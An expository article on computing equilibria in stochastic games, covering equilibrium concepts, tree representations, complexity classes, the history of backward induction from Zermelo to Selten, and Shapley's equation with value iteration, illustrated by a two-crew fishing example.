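# Computing equilibria in stochastic games with complete information, and what tree-shaped states change

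## What a stochastic game is, and four ways its states can form a tree

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of players who make decisions over many stages. At each stage the game is in some state, and every player chooses an action. Each player receives a payoff that depends on the state and everyone's actions, and the game then moves, partly by chance, to its next state. Lloyd Shapley (1953) introduced the idea in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists advertising, pricing and fisheries among the applications.

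To solve a stochastic game means to find an equilibrium, which is one strategy for each player such that nobody does better by switching alone. Mathematicians asked whether an equilibrium exists, and computer scientists later asked how long it takes to find one. Both answers depend heavily on how the states are connected. In some games, play can return to a state it has left. In others, the possible paths branch and never rejoin, so the states form a tree. Many games can be described either way, and the choice of description largely determines which algorithms work.

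### The parts of the game

Two boats fish the same lake, and each spring the fish stock is either full or sparse. Each crew decides whether to fish lightly or heavily that year. Heavy fishing always earns a crew more now, but it can leave fewer fish for the next year.

| Stock this year | Payoff for fishing lightly | Payoff for fishing heavily | Next year, if both fish lightly | Next year, if either fishes heavily |
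|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 6 | Full | Full or sparse, one half each |
| Sparse | 0 | 1 | Full or sparse, one half each | Sparse |

Deng and colleagues write the general model as a list of six parts, ⟨n, S, A, P, r, γ⟩, and the lake has all of them:

- The number of players, n. Here n = 2.
- A finite set S of states: full and sparse.
- A set Aᵢ of actions for each player i. A joint action a contains one action per player, so the two crews have 2 × 2 = 4 joint actions.
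- Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the players choose a in state s. If one crew fishes a full lake heavily, the chance of a sparse lake next year is one half.
- Stage payoffs rᵢ(s, a). A crew that fishes a full lake heavily earns 6, whatever the other does.
- A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which multiplies a payoff once for every year of waiting. With γ = 0.9, an income of 3 next year counts as 2.7 today.

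A player's total payoff is then the sum of γᵗ · rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) over all stages t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With γ = 0.9, an income of 3 every year for ever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the game continues. The crews would weigh the years the same way if the authorities closed the lake for good with probability 0.1 after each season. In the MIT lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, Farina (2024) adds a version with a fixed number of stages, called the horizon. In that version γ may equal 1, since a finite sum cannot diverge.

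In Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools*, the players know every past state, every past joint action and the current state when they choose their actions. Everyone then learns what the others did, and the next state is drawn with the probabilities P. Because the current state is public, the rest of the game after any history that ends in a full lake is identical to a game that starts with a full lake. Sorin calls this a recursive structure, and nearly every algorithm for these games relies on it.

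### Who knows what, and who moves when

Complete information means that every player knows the rules, all the payoffs and the current state. Players may still move at the same time. The two crews have complete information, but if both boats leave harbour at dawn, neither crew knows what the other will do that day. Perfect information also requires that only one player moves at each state, as in chess. Computer scientists call games with perfect information turn-based and games with simultaneous moves concurrent. In *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, each state of a turn-based game has an owner, the only player who chooses there. Poker has neither complete nor perfect information in these senses, because each player's cards are part of the state and the other players cannot see them. Sorin notes that the usual recursive structure is lost when some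 player does not know the state.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) represents a turn-based, two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as a directed graph. Each vertex either belongs to one of the players, Max or Min, or is random. The owner of a vertex picks one of its outgoing edges, and at a random vertex each edge has a fixed probability. On a finite graph, each player has an optimal strategy that always takes the same edge from the same vertex, so neither needs to randomise. When players move simultaneously, they may need to. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict loses every time, so both have to toss their coins.

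### Strategies, and what makes them an equilibrium

A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation that could arise. In its most general form, it assigns a probability to each action after each history. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state and the stage number, and a stationary strategy only on the current state. Farina points out that every stationary strategy is Markov, and every Markov strategy is trivially history-dependent. "Fish lightly until someone has fished heavily, then fish heavily for ever" depends on the history. "Fish lightly until the final season, then heavily" depends only on the season, and "fish heavily when the lake is full and lightly when it is sparse" is stationary. Without randomisation, each crew has four stationary strategies, because it chooses one of two actions in each of two states. With a hundred states it would have 2¹⁰⁰, and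 Deng and colleagues remark that this number is exponential in the number of states.

Once every player has a strategy, each finite history has a probability, found by multiplying the probabilities of the actions chosen and the next state reached at every step. *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* gives the formal construction. Expected payoffs, and therefore equilibria, are defined using these probabilities.

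A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both crews always fishing heavily is a Nash equilibrium. If one crew fishes heavily every year, the other can't affect the future of the lake, so it does best to take the larger catch. Each crew's discounted earnings are then about 19.1 starting from a full lake and exactly 10 starting from a sparse one.

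If both crews always fish lightly, each earns 30 from a full lake. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the best reply to a crew that always fishes lightly is to fish heavily whenever the lake is full and let it recover whenever it is sparse, which earns 33. Deviating therefore gains 3 from a full lake and about 2.5 from a sparse one. The pair of strategies is called an epsilon-equilibrium for epsilon = 3, meaning that no player can gain more than epsilon by deviating. Many algorithms compute only approximate equilibria, and epsilon measures how far off they are.

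A Nash equilibrium can rely on an empty threat. Suppose one crew already works the lake and a newcomer is deciding whether to buy a boat. If the newcomer stays away, the established crew earns 5 and the newcomer 0. If the newcomer buys, the established crew can share the lake, which gives each of them 2, or strip it bare, which gives the established crew 0 and the newcomer -1. "Strip the lake if anyone comes" and "stay away" form a Nash equilibrium, but the threat is empty because the established crew would do better to share if the newcomer did buy. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that never occur if everyone follows the plan. In this example, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for the newcomer to buy and the established crew to share.

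The original pair of crews can do better than 19.1 with a credible threat. Both fish lightly until someone fishes heavily, and then both fish heavily forever. On a full lake, a crew that keeps to this plan earns 30, while a crew that breaks it earns about 19.1, the value of the heavy fishing that follows. The threat is credible because heavy fishing by both is itself an equilibrium from either state. The plan is therefore subgame-perfect, but it depends on past play.

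A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state, and on the stage number if the horizon is finite. Deng and colleagues define the stationary version by requiring that, from every state, no player can get a higher payoff by switching to another stationary strategy while the others keep theirs. Checking stationary deviations is enough because a player with stationary opponents faces a Markov decision process, a one-person decision problem in which some stationary strategy is always optimal. Requiring this from every state makes the equilibrium subgame-perfect, because after any history the rest of the game is a copy of the game that starts in the current state.

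Every Markov perfect equilibrium is thus subgame-perfect, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is an epsilon-equilibrium for any epsilon. The fishing examples show that none of these inclusions holds in reverse. They also show that players can lose value when their strategies ignore the past, since the plan worth 30 is unavailable if the crews' choices can depend only on the current state of the lake.

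### Four kinds of tree

The newcomer's decision is a finite game tree. Play starts at one point, every move leads to a new state, and exactly one history leads to each state. The tree has two decisions and three endings. Backward induction solves it by settling the last decision first (share), replacing that decision with the resulting payoffs, and then settling the first decision. Textbooks disagree about whether nodes or histories are the basic objects. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) builds the tree from nodes and recovers the histories by reading paths. He notes that the standard text by Osborne and Rubinstein builds it from histories, and that the two constructions are equivalent.

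The lake game's states do not form a tree, because the lake can be sparse this year and full again the next. But any such game can be redrawn as a tree by treating every sequence of past play as a separate node. Farina calls this "unrolling" the game, and the result is its history tree. Starting from a full lake, one year of fishing can go in seven ways. Either both crews fish lightly and the lake stays full, or one of the three other joint actions occurs and the lake ends up in either state. Two years can go in 43 ways and ten years in more than 52 million. If the game never ends, the tree is infinite. The plan that punishes heavy fishing is defined on this tree, because what it prescribes at a full lake depends on what happened before.

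An event tree records only chance events that the players observe but do not influence. Suppose each year is wet or dry, and the weather sets the price of fish. Each node is a possible weather record, and there are 1,024 of them after ten years. The crews' actions affect what they earn at a node but not which node comes next. The event tree is therefore much smaller than the history tree of the same game, which also branches on every choice the crews make.

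In the remaining case the state itself is a tree, and the players make it grow. In an online discussion, for example, each new message replies to the opening post or to an earlier message, and the state is the whole thread so far. Bitcoin mining is the best-studied example, with blocks of transactions in place of messages. Play can never return to an earlier state, since a thread only gets longer. Yet the game's states do not form a tree, because different sequences of replies can produce the same thread. Ten messages can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 different patterns of reply, but these produce only 1,842 different states if the shape of the thread matters and the order in which its branches grew does not.

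A tree has no cycles, so an algorithm can start at the ends, where no decisions remain, and work back to the start using only values it has already computed. But a history tree can be very large. For ten seasons on the lake it has more than 52 million endings, whereas the state graph, which has an edge wherever play can move from one state to another, has two vertices. If the horizon is fixed, an algorithm can instead work backwards over pairs of state and season, which avoids cycles and requires solving only twenty small games for ten seasons and two states. However, this method finds only Markov equilibria, so it misses any equilibrium that relies on memory. With no horizon, the history tree has no ends to start from. Shapley instead used an equation on the state graph that relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it.

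### Measuring the work

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time against the size of its input, meaning the number of symbols needed to write the problem down. If each of n players has A actions, a stochastic game with |S| states takes up to |S| · Aⁿ · (n + |S|) numbers, because each state and joint action needs n payoffs and |S| probabilities. The lake takes 32. Written as a tree covering ten seasons, the same game has tens of millions of nodes. An algorithm that visits each node once is fast relative to the size of the tree but hopelessly slow relative to the 32 numbers. A claim that a game "can be solved efficiently" therefore means little unless we know which description the algorithm receives. The gap can be much wider. "Each year is wet or dry with equal chance, for forty years" is one line of text, but its event tree has about a trillion final nodes.

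An algorithm is usually considered fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Comparing every pair of names on a guest list takes polynomial time, and a list of 60 names has 1,770 pairs. Trying every subset of the guests takes exponential time, and 60 names have more than a billion billion subsets. Quasi-polynomial time, n raised to a power of log n, lies in between. With n = 60 and the power log₂ n, it is about 30 billion steps. The size of the numbers in the input also matters. A payoff of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, so an algorithm whose steps grow in proportion to the payoff is not polynomial. Lu and colleagues aim for the strictest standard, strongly polynomial time, in which the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a fixed power of the graph's size, however large the payoffs are, and the intermediate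 numbers stay reasonably short.

Many problems have no known polynomial algorithm, although a proposed answer is easy to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. One example is whether some tour of fifty given cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, where the proof is the tour itself. The opposite question, whether every tour is at least 1,000 kilometres long, belongs to coNP, the class in which every "no" has such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP has a polynomial algorithm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still counted it as unsolved in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a November 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity.

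One question in both classes, according to *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022), is which player has the better chance of winning a simple stochastic game, a turn-based game in which Max tries to reach a target and Min tries to prevent it. A stationary strategy for Max can serve as proof that Max can win with probability at least one half. Once that strategy is fixed, Min faces a Markov decision process, so a checker can compute Min's best reply in polynomial time. A strategy for Min proves the opposite answer in the same way. Membership in both classes suggested that these games might be easy, but for decades nobody found a polynomial algorithm for them. Lu and colleagues report that in October 2026 OpenAI released a quasi-polynomial algorithm for a wider class of turn-based games that includes them.

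Equilibria in general-sum games, where the players' interests need not be opposed, call for another complexity class, PPAD. An equilibrium always exists, so the hard part is finding one. The problem is like searching a building whose rooms are joined by one-way corridors, with at most one corridor into each room and at most one out. If you start in a room with a way out and no way in, following the corridors must lead you to a dead end, because your path cannot loop back on itself or go on forever. But if the building has 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, getting there may take impractically long. PPAD is the class of search problems whose solutions exist for this reason. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the hardest of them, which are called PPAD-complete.

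Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player moves once is PPAD-complete. Such a game is a stochastic game with a single state and γ = 0, so stochastic games are at least as hard. Deng and colleagues proved that computing an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, and so no harder.

Farina describes backward induction over states as efficient. This is true of turn-based games, where each step only compares a few numbers, and of zero-sum games with simultaneous moves, where each step is a linear program solvable in polynomial time. If the moves are simultaneous and the game is not zero-sum, each step requires finding a Nash equilibrium, which can be PPAD-complete even in a tree with a single decision point.

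## Solving a finite game tree from its last moves, 1913 to 1975

### Chess before backward induction

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the first formal theorem about games in a 1913 article on chess. Textbooks often credit him with backward induction, but Schwalbe and Walker (1997), who translated the article into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found no backward induction in it.

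Zermelo wanted to define a winning position without referring to how well anyone plays. He described what game theorists now call a winning strategy as a set of continuations. Every continuation in the set ends in a win for White, and wherever Black could have moved differently, the set also contains a continuation with that other move. If such a set exists, White can win whatever Black does. Otherwise, White may still be able to put off defeat forever, which counts as a draw. If White can't do that either, Black can force a win.

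Zermelo was mainly interested in how long a win takes. His version of chess had no stopping rule, so play could return to the same position indefinitely. He claimed that White never needs more moves to win than there are positions, because a longer win would pass through some position twice, and White could have played on the first visit what he played on the second. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König objected in 1927 that Black need not reply in the same way both times. László Kalmár repaired the argument soon afterwards. He characterised White's winning positions as the smallest set that contains every position where White is to move and can move into the set, and every position where Black is to move and all moves lead into the set. Kalmár also studied a "script game", which is the history tree of the original game. He proved that a player who can force a win by using the record of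 past moves can also do so by looking only at the board.

Schwalbe and Walker trace the first proof by backward induction to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). By then von Neumann had proved that every two-player zero-sum game with perfect information and finitely many moves has a solution in pure strategies, which never randomise. Harold Kuhn extended the theorem to any number of players in 1953 by replacing the zero-sum solution with Nash equilibrium, as Aumann explains in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960). Kuhn was the first to mention Zermelo in connection with induction, which may be how backward induction came to be misattributed to Zermelo.

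Maschler, Solan and Zamir give the modern proof of the chess theorem in *Game Theory*. They assume that the length of a game is bounded and work backward through the tree of possible histories. Suppose White is to move. If some move leads to a node where White can force a win, White can force a win here too. If every move leads to a node where Black can force a win, Black can force a win here. Otherwise both players can force at least a draw. The same reasoning applies when Black is to move, so the results of finished games determine the results at the nodes just before them, and so on back to the opening. The proof shows that one of these three cases holds at the opening but not which one, because the tree is far too large to work through.

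### The algorithm

For general payoffs, the input is a finite tree in which every ending lists one payoff per player. Each other node belongs either to a player or to chance, and a chance node has a fixed probability on each of its branches. The algorithm repeats these steps until only the root is left:

1. Pick a node whose branches all lead to endings.
2. If a player owns the node, choose a branch that gives this player the highest payoff. Record the choice, and copy that ending's whole list of payoffs to the node.
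3. If the node belongs to chance, multiply each ending's payoffs by the probability of its branch, add the results for each player, and write the totals at the node.
4. Delete the branches below the node, which now counts as an ending.

The recorded choices are the players' strategies, and the payoffs at the root are the players' average payoffs under those strategies. The record covers every node, including those that play will never reach.

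The algorithm handles each branch once. A tree with m nodes has m − 1 branches, and each takes at most about 2n arithmetic operations for n players. *Backward Induction*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes the method as a single depth-first pass that takes time linear in the size of the tree. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) adds that separate processors can work on neighbouring subtrees at the same time, because the subtrees don't affect each other.

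In a small example game, player 1 chooses between Stop, which pays (2, 5), and Go. Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair. After Go, the game ends at (6, 0) with probability 1/2. Otherwise, player 2 chooses between Share, which pays (3, 3), and Punish, which pays (−4, 0).

The algorithm starts with player 2, who shares because 3 is more than 0, so that node is worth (3, 3). The coin node is worth ½ · (6, 0) + ½ · (3, 3) = (4.5, 1.5). Player 1 then chooses Go because 4.5 is more than 2, so the result is Go and Share.

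Player 2 would much rather have player 1 stop, and can bring this about with a threat. If player 2 plans to punish, Go is worth only ½ · 6 + ½ · (−4) = 1 to player 1, who then does better with Stop. Player 2 gives up nothing by planning this, because play never reaches the node where the plan would apply. Stop and Punish therefore form a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (2, 5). Planning to punish with probability at least 5/7 is enough to keep player 1 at Stop. But if player 1 did choose Go and the coin gave player 2 the move, carrying out the threat would lower player 2's payoff by 3.

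The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame-perfect equilibrium in 1965 to exclude such cases. His article was about an oligopoly, a market with a few competing firms, where demand changes slowly. A subgame is a node and everything below it. Stop and Punish are not an equilibrium in the subgame that starts with player 2's choice.

### Why checking one move at a time is enough

Checking subgame perfection directly from its definition takes a great many comparisons, because the number of pure strategies multiplies with every node and no player may have a better one in any subgame. The one-deviation principle makes nearly all of these comparisons unnecessary. As stated in the University of Freiburg's lecture slides *Game Theory* (2013), strategies in a finite tree form a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no player, at any node, can gain by changing only the choice at that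 node and following the original plan afterwards.

One direction is immediate, because if a player can gain this way at some node, the strategies are not a Nash equilibrium in the subgame that starts there.

For the other direction, suppose the strategies are not subgame-perfect. Then some player has a profitable deviation in some subgame. Among that player's profitable deviations there, take one that changes the choice at the fewest nodes. Because the tree is finite, one of the changed nodes, x, has no changed node below it. The player's expected payoff from the deviation is p · u + c, where p is the probability that play reaches x, u is the expected payoff from x onwards, and c is the contribution of play that misses x. The choice at x affects only u.

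If undoing the change at x while keeping the others did not lower u, it would not lower the total either. The player would then have a profitable deviation with one change fewer, which is impossible because the original deviation had the fewest changes of any profitable one. So undoing the change must lower u. The new choice at x, followed by the original plan, therefore earns more from x onwards than the original choice did. The player can gain by changing a single choice, which completes the proof.

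The algorithm passes this test because each choice it records at a node is the best one available given the choices already recorded below. Conversely, every choice in a subgame-perfect equilibrium is the best one given what follows, so the algorithm could have recorded it. Apt and Simon conclude that the possible runs of the algorithm produce exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria in pure strategies.

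In an infinite tree, a deviation may have no last node where it changes the player's move, so the argument fails. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that the principle still holds when each player moves only finitely often, or when payoffs are continuous at infinity, which roughly means that the distant future has very little effect on them.

Backward induction can still predict people's behavior poorly. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. In Apt and Simon's version, the payoffs for stopping at the six successive turns are (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4), (5, 3) and (4, 6), and the payoffs for continuing to the end are (6, 5). At the last turn, player 2 stops to get 6 instead of 5. Player 1 expects this and stops one turn earlier to get 5 instead of 4. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so player 1 stops at once and the players get (1, 0).

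Aumann later defended this result by showing that, in a game without ties, players reach the backward-induction outcome if their rationality is common knowledge. His definition of rationality requires players to be rational at all their nodes, including those that rational players would never reach. In the centipede game, player 2 moves only if player 1 has already done something the theory rules out, and it is not obvious that player 2 should still trust player 1's rationality after that.

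### Ties

If no ties arise, the algorithm has only one possible run, and the game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In trees without chance nodes, a sufficient condition from Apt and Simon is that no player who moves at a node receives the same payoff at two different endings below it. With chance nodes this is not enough, because expected payoffs can tie even when the payoffs at the endings differ. If Stop paid player 1 4.5 instead of 2, all four of player 1's possible payoffs would still be different, but player 1 would be indifferent between Stop and Go. Either choice, or any mixture of the two, would then form a subgame-perfect equilibrium with Share, and player 2's expected payoff could be anything from 1.5 to 5.

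In the ultimatum game, player 1 proposes to keep x per cent of some good, where x is a whole number, and player 2 accepts or rejects. If player 2 rejects, both get nothing. Every possible division is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, because player 2 can threaten to reject anything worse. Subgame perfection leaves only two pure-strategy equilibria, even though player 2 is indifferent when offered zero. Player 2 must accept any positive share. If player 2 would also accept zero, player 1 asks for 100 per cent, and if not, player 1 asks for 99. In experiments, people often play neither equilibrium.

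A tie low in the tree can have large effects higher up. *An Efficient Optimal-Equilibrium Algorithm for Two-player Game Trees* (Littman, Ravi and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which player 2 moves first and can end the game at (1000, 4) or give the move to player 1, who then chooses between (2, 3) and (2, 100). Player 1 gets 2 either way. If player 1 would choose (2, 100), player 2 passes the move and player 1 gets 2. If player 1 would choose (2, 3), player 2 ends the game and player 1 gets 1000.

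Player 1 can also randomise. If player 1 chooses (2, 3) with probability α, passing the move is worth 100 − 97α to player 2, which is at least 4 when α is at most 96/97. Every such α gives a different equilibrium. The algorithm returns only one equilibrium because it records a single list of payoffs at each node, and the branch it picks at player 1's node determines what player 2 does. Breaking each tie in favour of the larger total can miss the best equilibrium. Here it leads to (2, 100) instead of (1000, 4). Finding the best equilibrium requires a different algorithm that keeps track of many possible payoffs at once.

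Demichelis, Ritzberger and Swinkels (2002), in *The Simple Geometry of Perfect Information Games*, proved that even with ties, all the subgame-perfect equilibria of a finite game with perfect information form one connected set. In Littman and colleagues' example, a continuous path of equilibria starts at (2, 100). Along it, α first rises to 96/97, where player 2 becomes indifferent. Player 2 then shifts gradually from passing the move to ending the game, and α rises the rest of the way to 1.

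In a zero-sum game, two branches that are worth the same to one player are also worth the same to the other, so every run of the algorithm gives the same payoffs at the root, however it breaks ties.

### When players move at the same time

The algorithm also works on trees in which players move simultaneously at some nodes. Once it has payoffs for the nodes that follow, it treats a simultaneous move as a table of payoffs with one entry for each joint action. It finds an equilibrium of the table, records the probability with which each player chooses each action, and assigns the players' expected payoffs to the node. The one-deviation principle still justifies the method because its proof changes one player's choices and holds everyone else's fixed.

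In a zero-sum game, a linear program solves each table. Let M(a, b) be what player 1 receives when player 1 plays a and player 2 plays b. The program finds the probabilities xₐ, adding up to 1, that give the largest v such that Σₐ xₐ · M(a, b) ≥ v for every b. That v is the value of the node. If player 1's two actions earn 3 and −1 against player 2's first action, and −1 and 1 against the second, player 1 should play the first action with probability 1/3, which guarantees an average of 1/3 whatever player 2 does. The algorithm then uses 1/3 as this node's payoff when it computes the value of the node above. Each node needs one such program, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree.

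If the game is not zero-sum, the algorithm has to find a Nash equilibrium of each table, which is PPAD-complete. A table can also have several equilibria with different payoffs. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get (4, 1) if both choose A, (1, 4) if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The table has equilibria with payoffs (4, 1) and (1, 4), and a third, in which both randomise, with expected payoffs (0.8, 0.8). If player 1 can first stop for a payoff of 2, player 1 continues only if both will choose A at the table. The equilibrium the algorithm selects for the table therefore determines whether play reaches it.

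In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025), Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman extend the method to trees with hidden information, solving one subgame at a time. They use it to train strategies by deep reinforcement learning. In their experiments, training against subgame-perfect equilibria approached equilibrium faster than training against ordinary Nash equilibria.

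Simultaneous moves also expose a weakness in subgame perfection. Suppose that, in the Stop/Go game, player 2 has to choose between Share and Punish without knowing what player 1 has done. The average payoffs are then:

| | Share | Punish |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Go | 4.5, 1.5 | 1, 0 |

The original game has the same table if we treat player 2's choice as a plan. But in the new version, player 2 does not know whether play has reached that choice, so no subgame starts there. The only subgame is the whole game, so Stop and Punish now count as subgame-perfect, although Punish never earns player 2 more than Share and sometimes earns less.

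Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) dealt with this problem by introducing a stricter kind of equilibrium. Selten renamed his 1965 concept from "perfect" to "subgame perfect" and gave the old name to the new concept, which economists also call trembling-hand perfection. According to Econlib, such an equilibrium survives when there is a small probability that a player's hand trembles and causes a mistake. If player 1 chooses Go by accident with probability ε, player 2 earns 1.5ε more from Share than from Punish, and so shares instead of carrying out the threat. Selten proved that every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect, and that at least one perfect equilibrium exists in every finite game whose players never forget what they have seen or done.

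## Discounted games that can return to the same state, 1953 to 1964

Backward induction starts from a last move, and a game that can return to a state may not have one. In the fishing game, the values of a full lake and a sparse lake depend on each other. If there is no final season, the history tree has no last moves either.

Shapley solved this problem for two-player zero-sum games in 1953 by treating the values as unknowns in a system of equations. Instead of a discount factor, his games have a positive probability of stopping at each stage, which depends on the state and the actions, as Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. If the smallest of these probabilities is q and no payoff is larger than R in absolute value, the expected total payoff is at most R + (1 − q)R + (1 − q)²R + … = R/q. Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information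 Stochastic Games*, treats this model as equivalent to the discounted one. One of Shapley's games becomes a discounted game with γ = 1 − q if any stopping probability above q leads to an added state that pays nothing forever.

### Shapley's equation

Let w(s) be a guess at the value of each state s. The guess turns every state into a one-shot game, because it replaces the whole future with a number. If player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b in state s, the entry in the table is

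r(s, a, b) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · w(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Let (Tw)(s) be the value of this table. The rule T, which turns one list of guesses into another, is the Shapley operator. The correct values v are a list that T leaves unchanged, so that v(s) = (Tv)(s) in every state. This is the same calculation that backward induction makes at a node with simultaneous moves, except that the unknown values now appear on both sides.

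The equation has exactly one solution because the operator T always brings two guesses w and u closer together. It satisfies ‖Tw − Tu‖ ≤ γ · ‖w − u‖, where ‖w − u‖ is the largest difference between the guesses at any state.

The proof starts with two tables B and C whose corresponding entries differ by at most d. A strategy that guarantees player 1 the value of B in table B guarantees at least that amount minus d in table C. So the value of C is at least the value of B minus d, and the same holds with B and C exchanged, which means the two values differ by at most d. Now let B and C be the tables that w and u produce in the same state. The payoffs r cancel, so corresponding entries differ by γ times an average of the gaps w(s′) − u(s′). An average of gaps can't exceed the largest gap, so d is at most γ · ‖w − u‖.

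Mathematicians call such an operator a contraction. If you apply it repeatedly to any starting guess, each change is at most γ times the one before, so the guesses converge to a solution. There can't be two solutions, because T would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are.

The solution also gives each player an optimal strategy. Suppose that in every state player 1 plays optimally in the table built from v. Whatever player 2 does, even if it depends on the whole history, the expected payoff at stage t plus γ times the expected value of the next state is at least v(sₜ). Multiply this inequality by γᵗ and add up the first k stages. Nearly all the v terms cancel, which leaves

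expected discounted payoff over k stages ≥ v(s₀) − γᵏ · (expected value of the state at stage k).

The last term shrinks to zero as k grows, so player 1 can guarantee v(s₀). By the same argument, player 2 can hold player 1 to v(s₀). So the numbers v(s) are the values of the game, and both players have stationary optimal strategies. Since these strategies are optimal from every state, they form a Markov perfect equilibrium.

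Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* shows that a strategy within ε of optimal in every table is within ε/(1 − γ) of optimal in the whole game, because losses of at most ε at each stage add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + ⋯.

### A game whose value is irrational

Repeating T until the numbers settle is called value iteration. It is easy to follow in a game with one state, where player 2 pays player 1 the following amounts:

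| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, and the players play again with probability ½ | 0, and the game ends |
| Bottom | 0, and the game ends | 1, and the game ends |

If the game is worth v, Top and Left together are worth 1 + v/2. When a two-by-two table has positive entries a and d on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, player 1 chooses the top row with probability d/(a + d) and gets ad/(a + d) on average against either column. With a = 1 + v/2 and d = 1, Shapley's equation becomes

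v = (1 + v/2) / (2 + v/2).

Multiplying out gives v² + 3v − 2 = 0, so v = (−3 + √17)/2, or about 0.5616. The other root, about −3.56, does not solve Shapley's equation, because it would make the top-left entry negative and the formula for the table would no longer apply. Player 1 chooses Top and player 2 chooses Left, each with probability of about 0.438.

Value iteration from 0 gives 1/2, then 5/9 ≈ 0.556, then 23/41 ≈ 0.561. Since γ = ½, the contraction bound guarantees only that the error at least halves at each step. It falls by a factor of about ten because an error in the guess matters only if play continues, which happens with probability 0.438² · ½ ≈ 0.096 under the optimal strategies.

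We can bound the error without knowing the true value. If the last round changed the guess by δ, all later rounds together can change it by at most γδ + γ²δ + … = γδ/(1 − γ). The third round changed the guess by 0.0054, so the error after it is at most 0.0054. The actual error is about 0.0006.

The rules of this game contain only the numbers 0, ½ and 1, but its value v is irrational. An algorithm that only adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares rational numbers therefore cannot return v exactly. In a finite tree with rational payoffs and probabilities, by contrast, every table has a rational value. For the one-state game, an algorithm can either return a rational number within a chosen distance ε of v or describe v exactly, for example as the only solution of x² + 3x − 2 = 0 between 0 and 1. That description is enough to decide whether v exceeds 0.56. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic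 Games* (Renault, 2019) shows that finitely many polynomial inequalities define the values and optimal strategies of any finite discounted zero-sum game, so such a description always exists.

The same game can have a rational value for one discount factor and an irrational value for another. In one of Renault's examples, the players repeat a two-by-two table as long as their choices lead to its top-left corner, which gives a payoff of 0. The bottom-right corner gives 0 forever, and the other two corners give 1 forever. If payoffs are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that 1 forever is worth 1, the value is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which is 2/3 for γ = ¾ and 2 − √2 for γ = ½.

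Value iteration discards the strategies it finds. Raghavan describes two algorithms that use them. Hoffman and Karp's algorithm takes player 2's optimal strategies in the current tables and solves the Markov decision process that player 1 then faces. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's algorithm fixes both players' strategies and solves linear equations for the resulting payoffs, much like Newton's method. In the √17 game, it goes from 0 to 4/7 and then to 260/463, which is within three millionths of the true value, while value iteration needs six rounds to do better. The convergence of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's algorithm has been proved only for games where the players' actions have a limited effect on the transitions. In Michèle Breton's tests on random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state, it was the fastest method whenever it converged.

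### How much of the history tree is enough

An infinite history tree can be cut off at some depth if what lies below is worth little. If no payoff is larger than R in absolute value, everything after the first k stages is worth at most

γᵏR + γᵏ⁺¹R + … = γᵏR/(1 − γ).

To make this at most ε, it is enough to keep

k ≥ ln(R / (ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ)

stages. On the lake, R = 6 and γ = 0.9, so 83 seasons are enough for an error below 0.01, and each further decimal digit takes about 22 more seasons.

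The history tree for 83 seasons has about 10⁶³ endings, but working backwards over pairs of state and season requires solving only 83 · 2 = 166 two-by-two tables, because all nodes with the same state and season can share a solution. In a zero-sum game, this gives the same value as solving the full tree, because each table has a unique value and players gain nothing from remembering more than the state and season. Value iteration starting from zero does the same calculation. After k rounds, it gives each state's value in the game that ends after k stages. Optimal strategies for this shortened game may depend on the stage number, whereas the infinite game has optimal strategies that depend only on the state.

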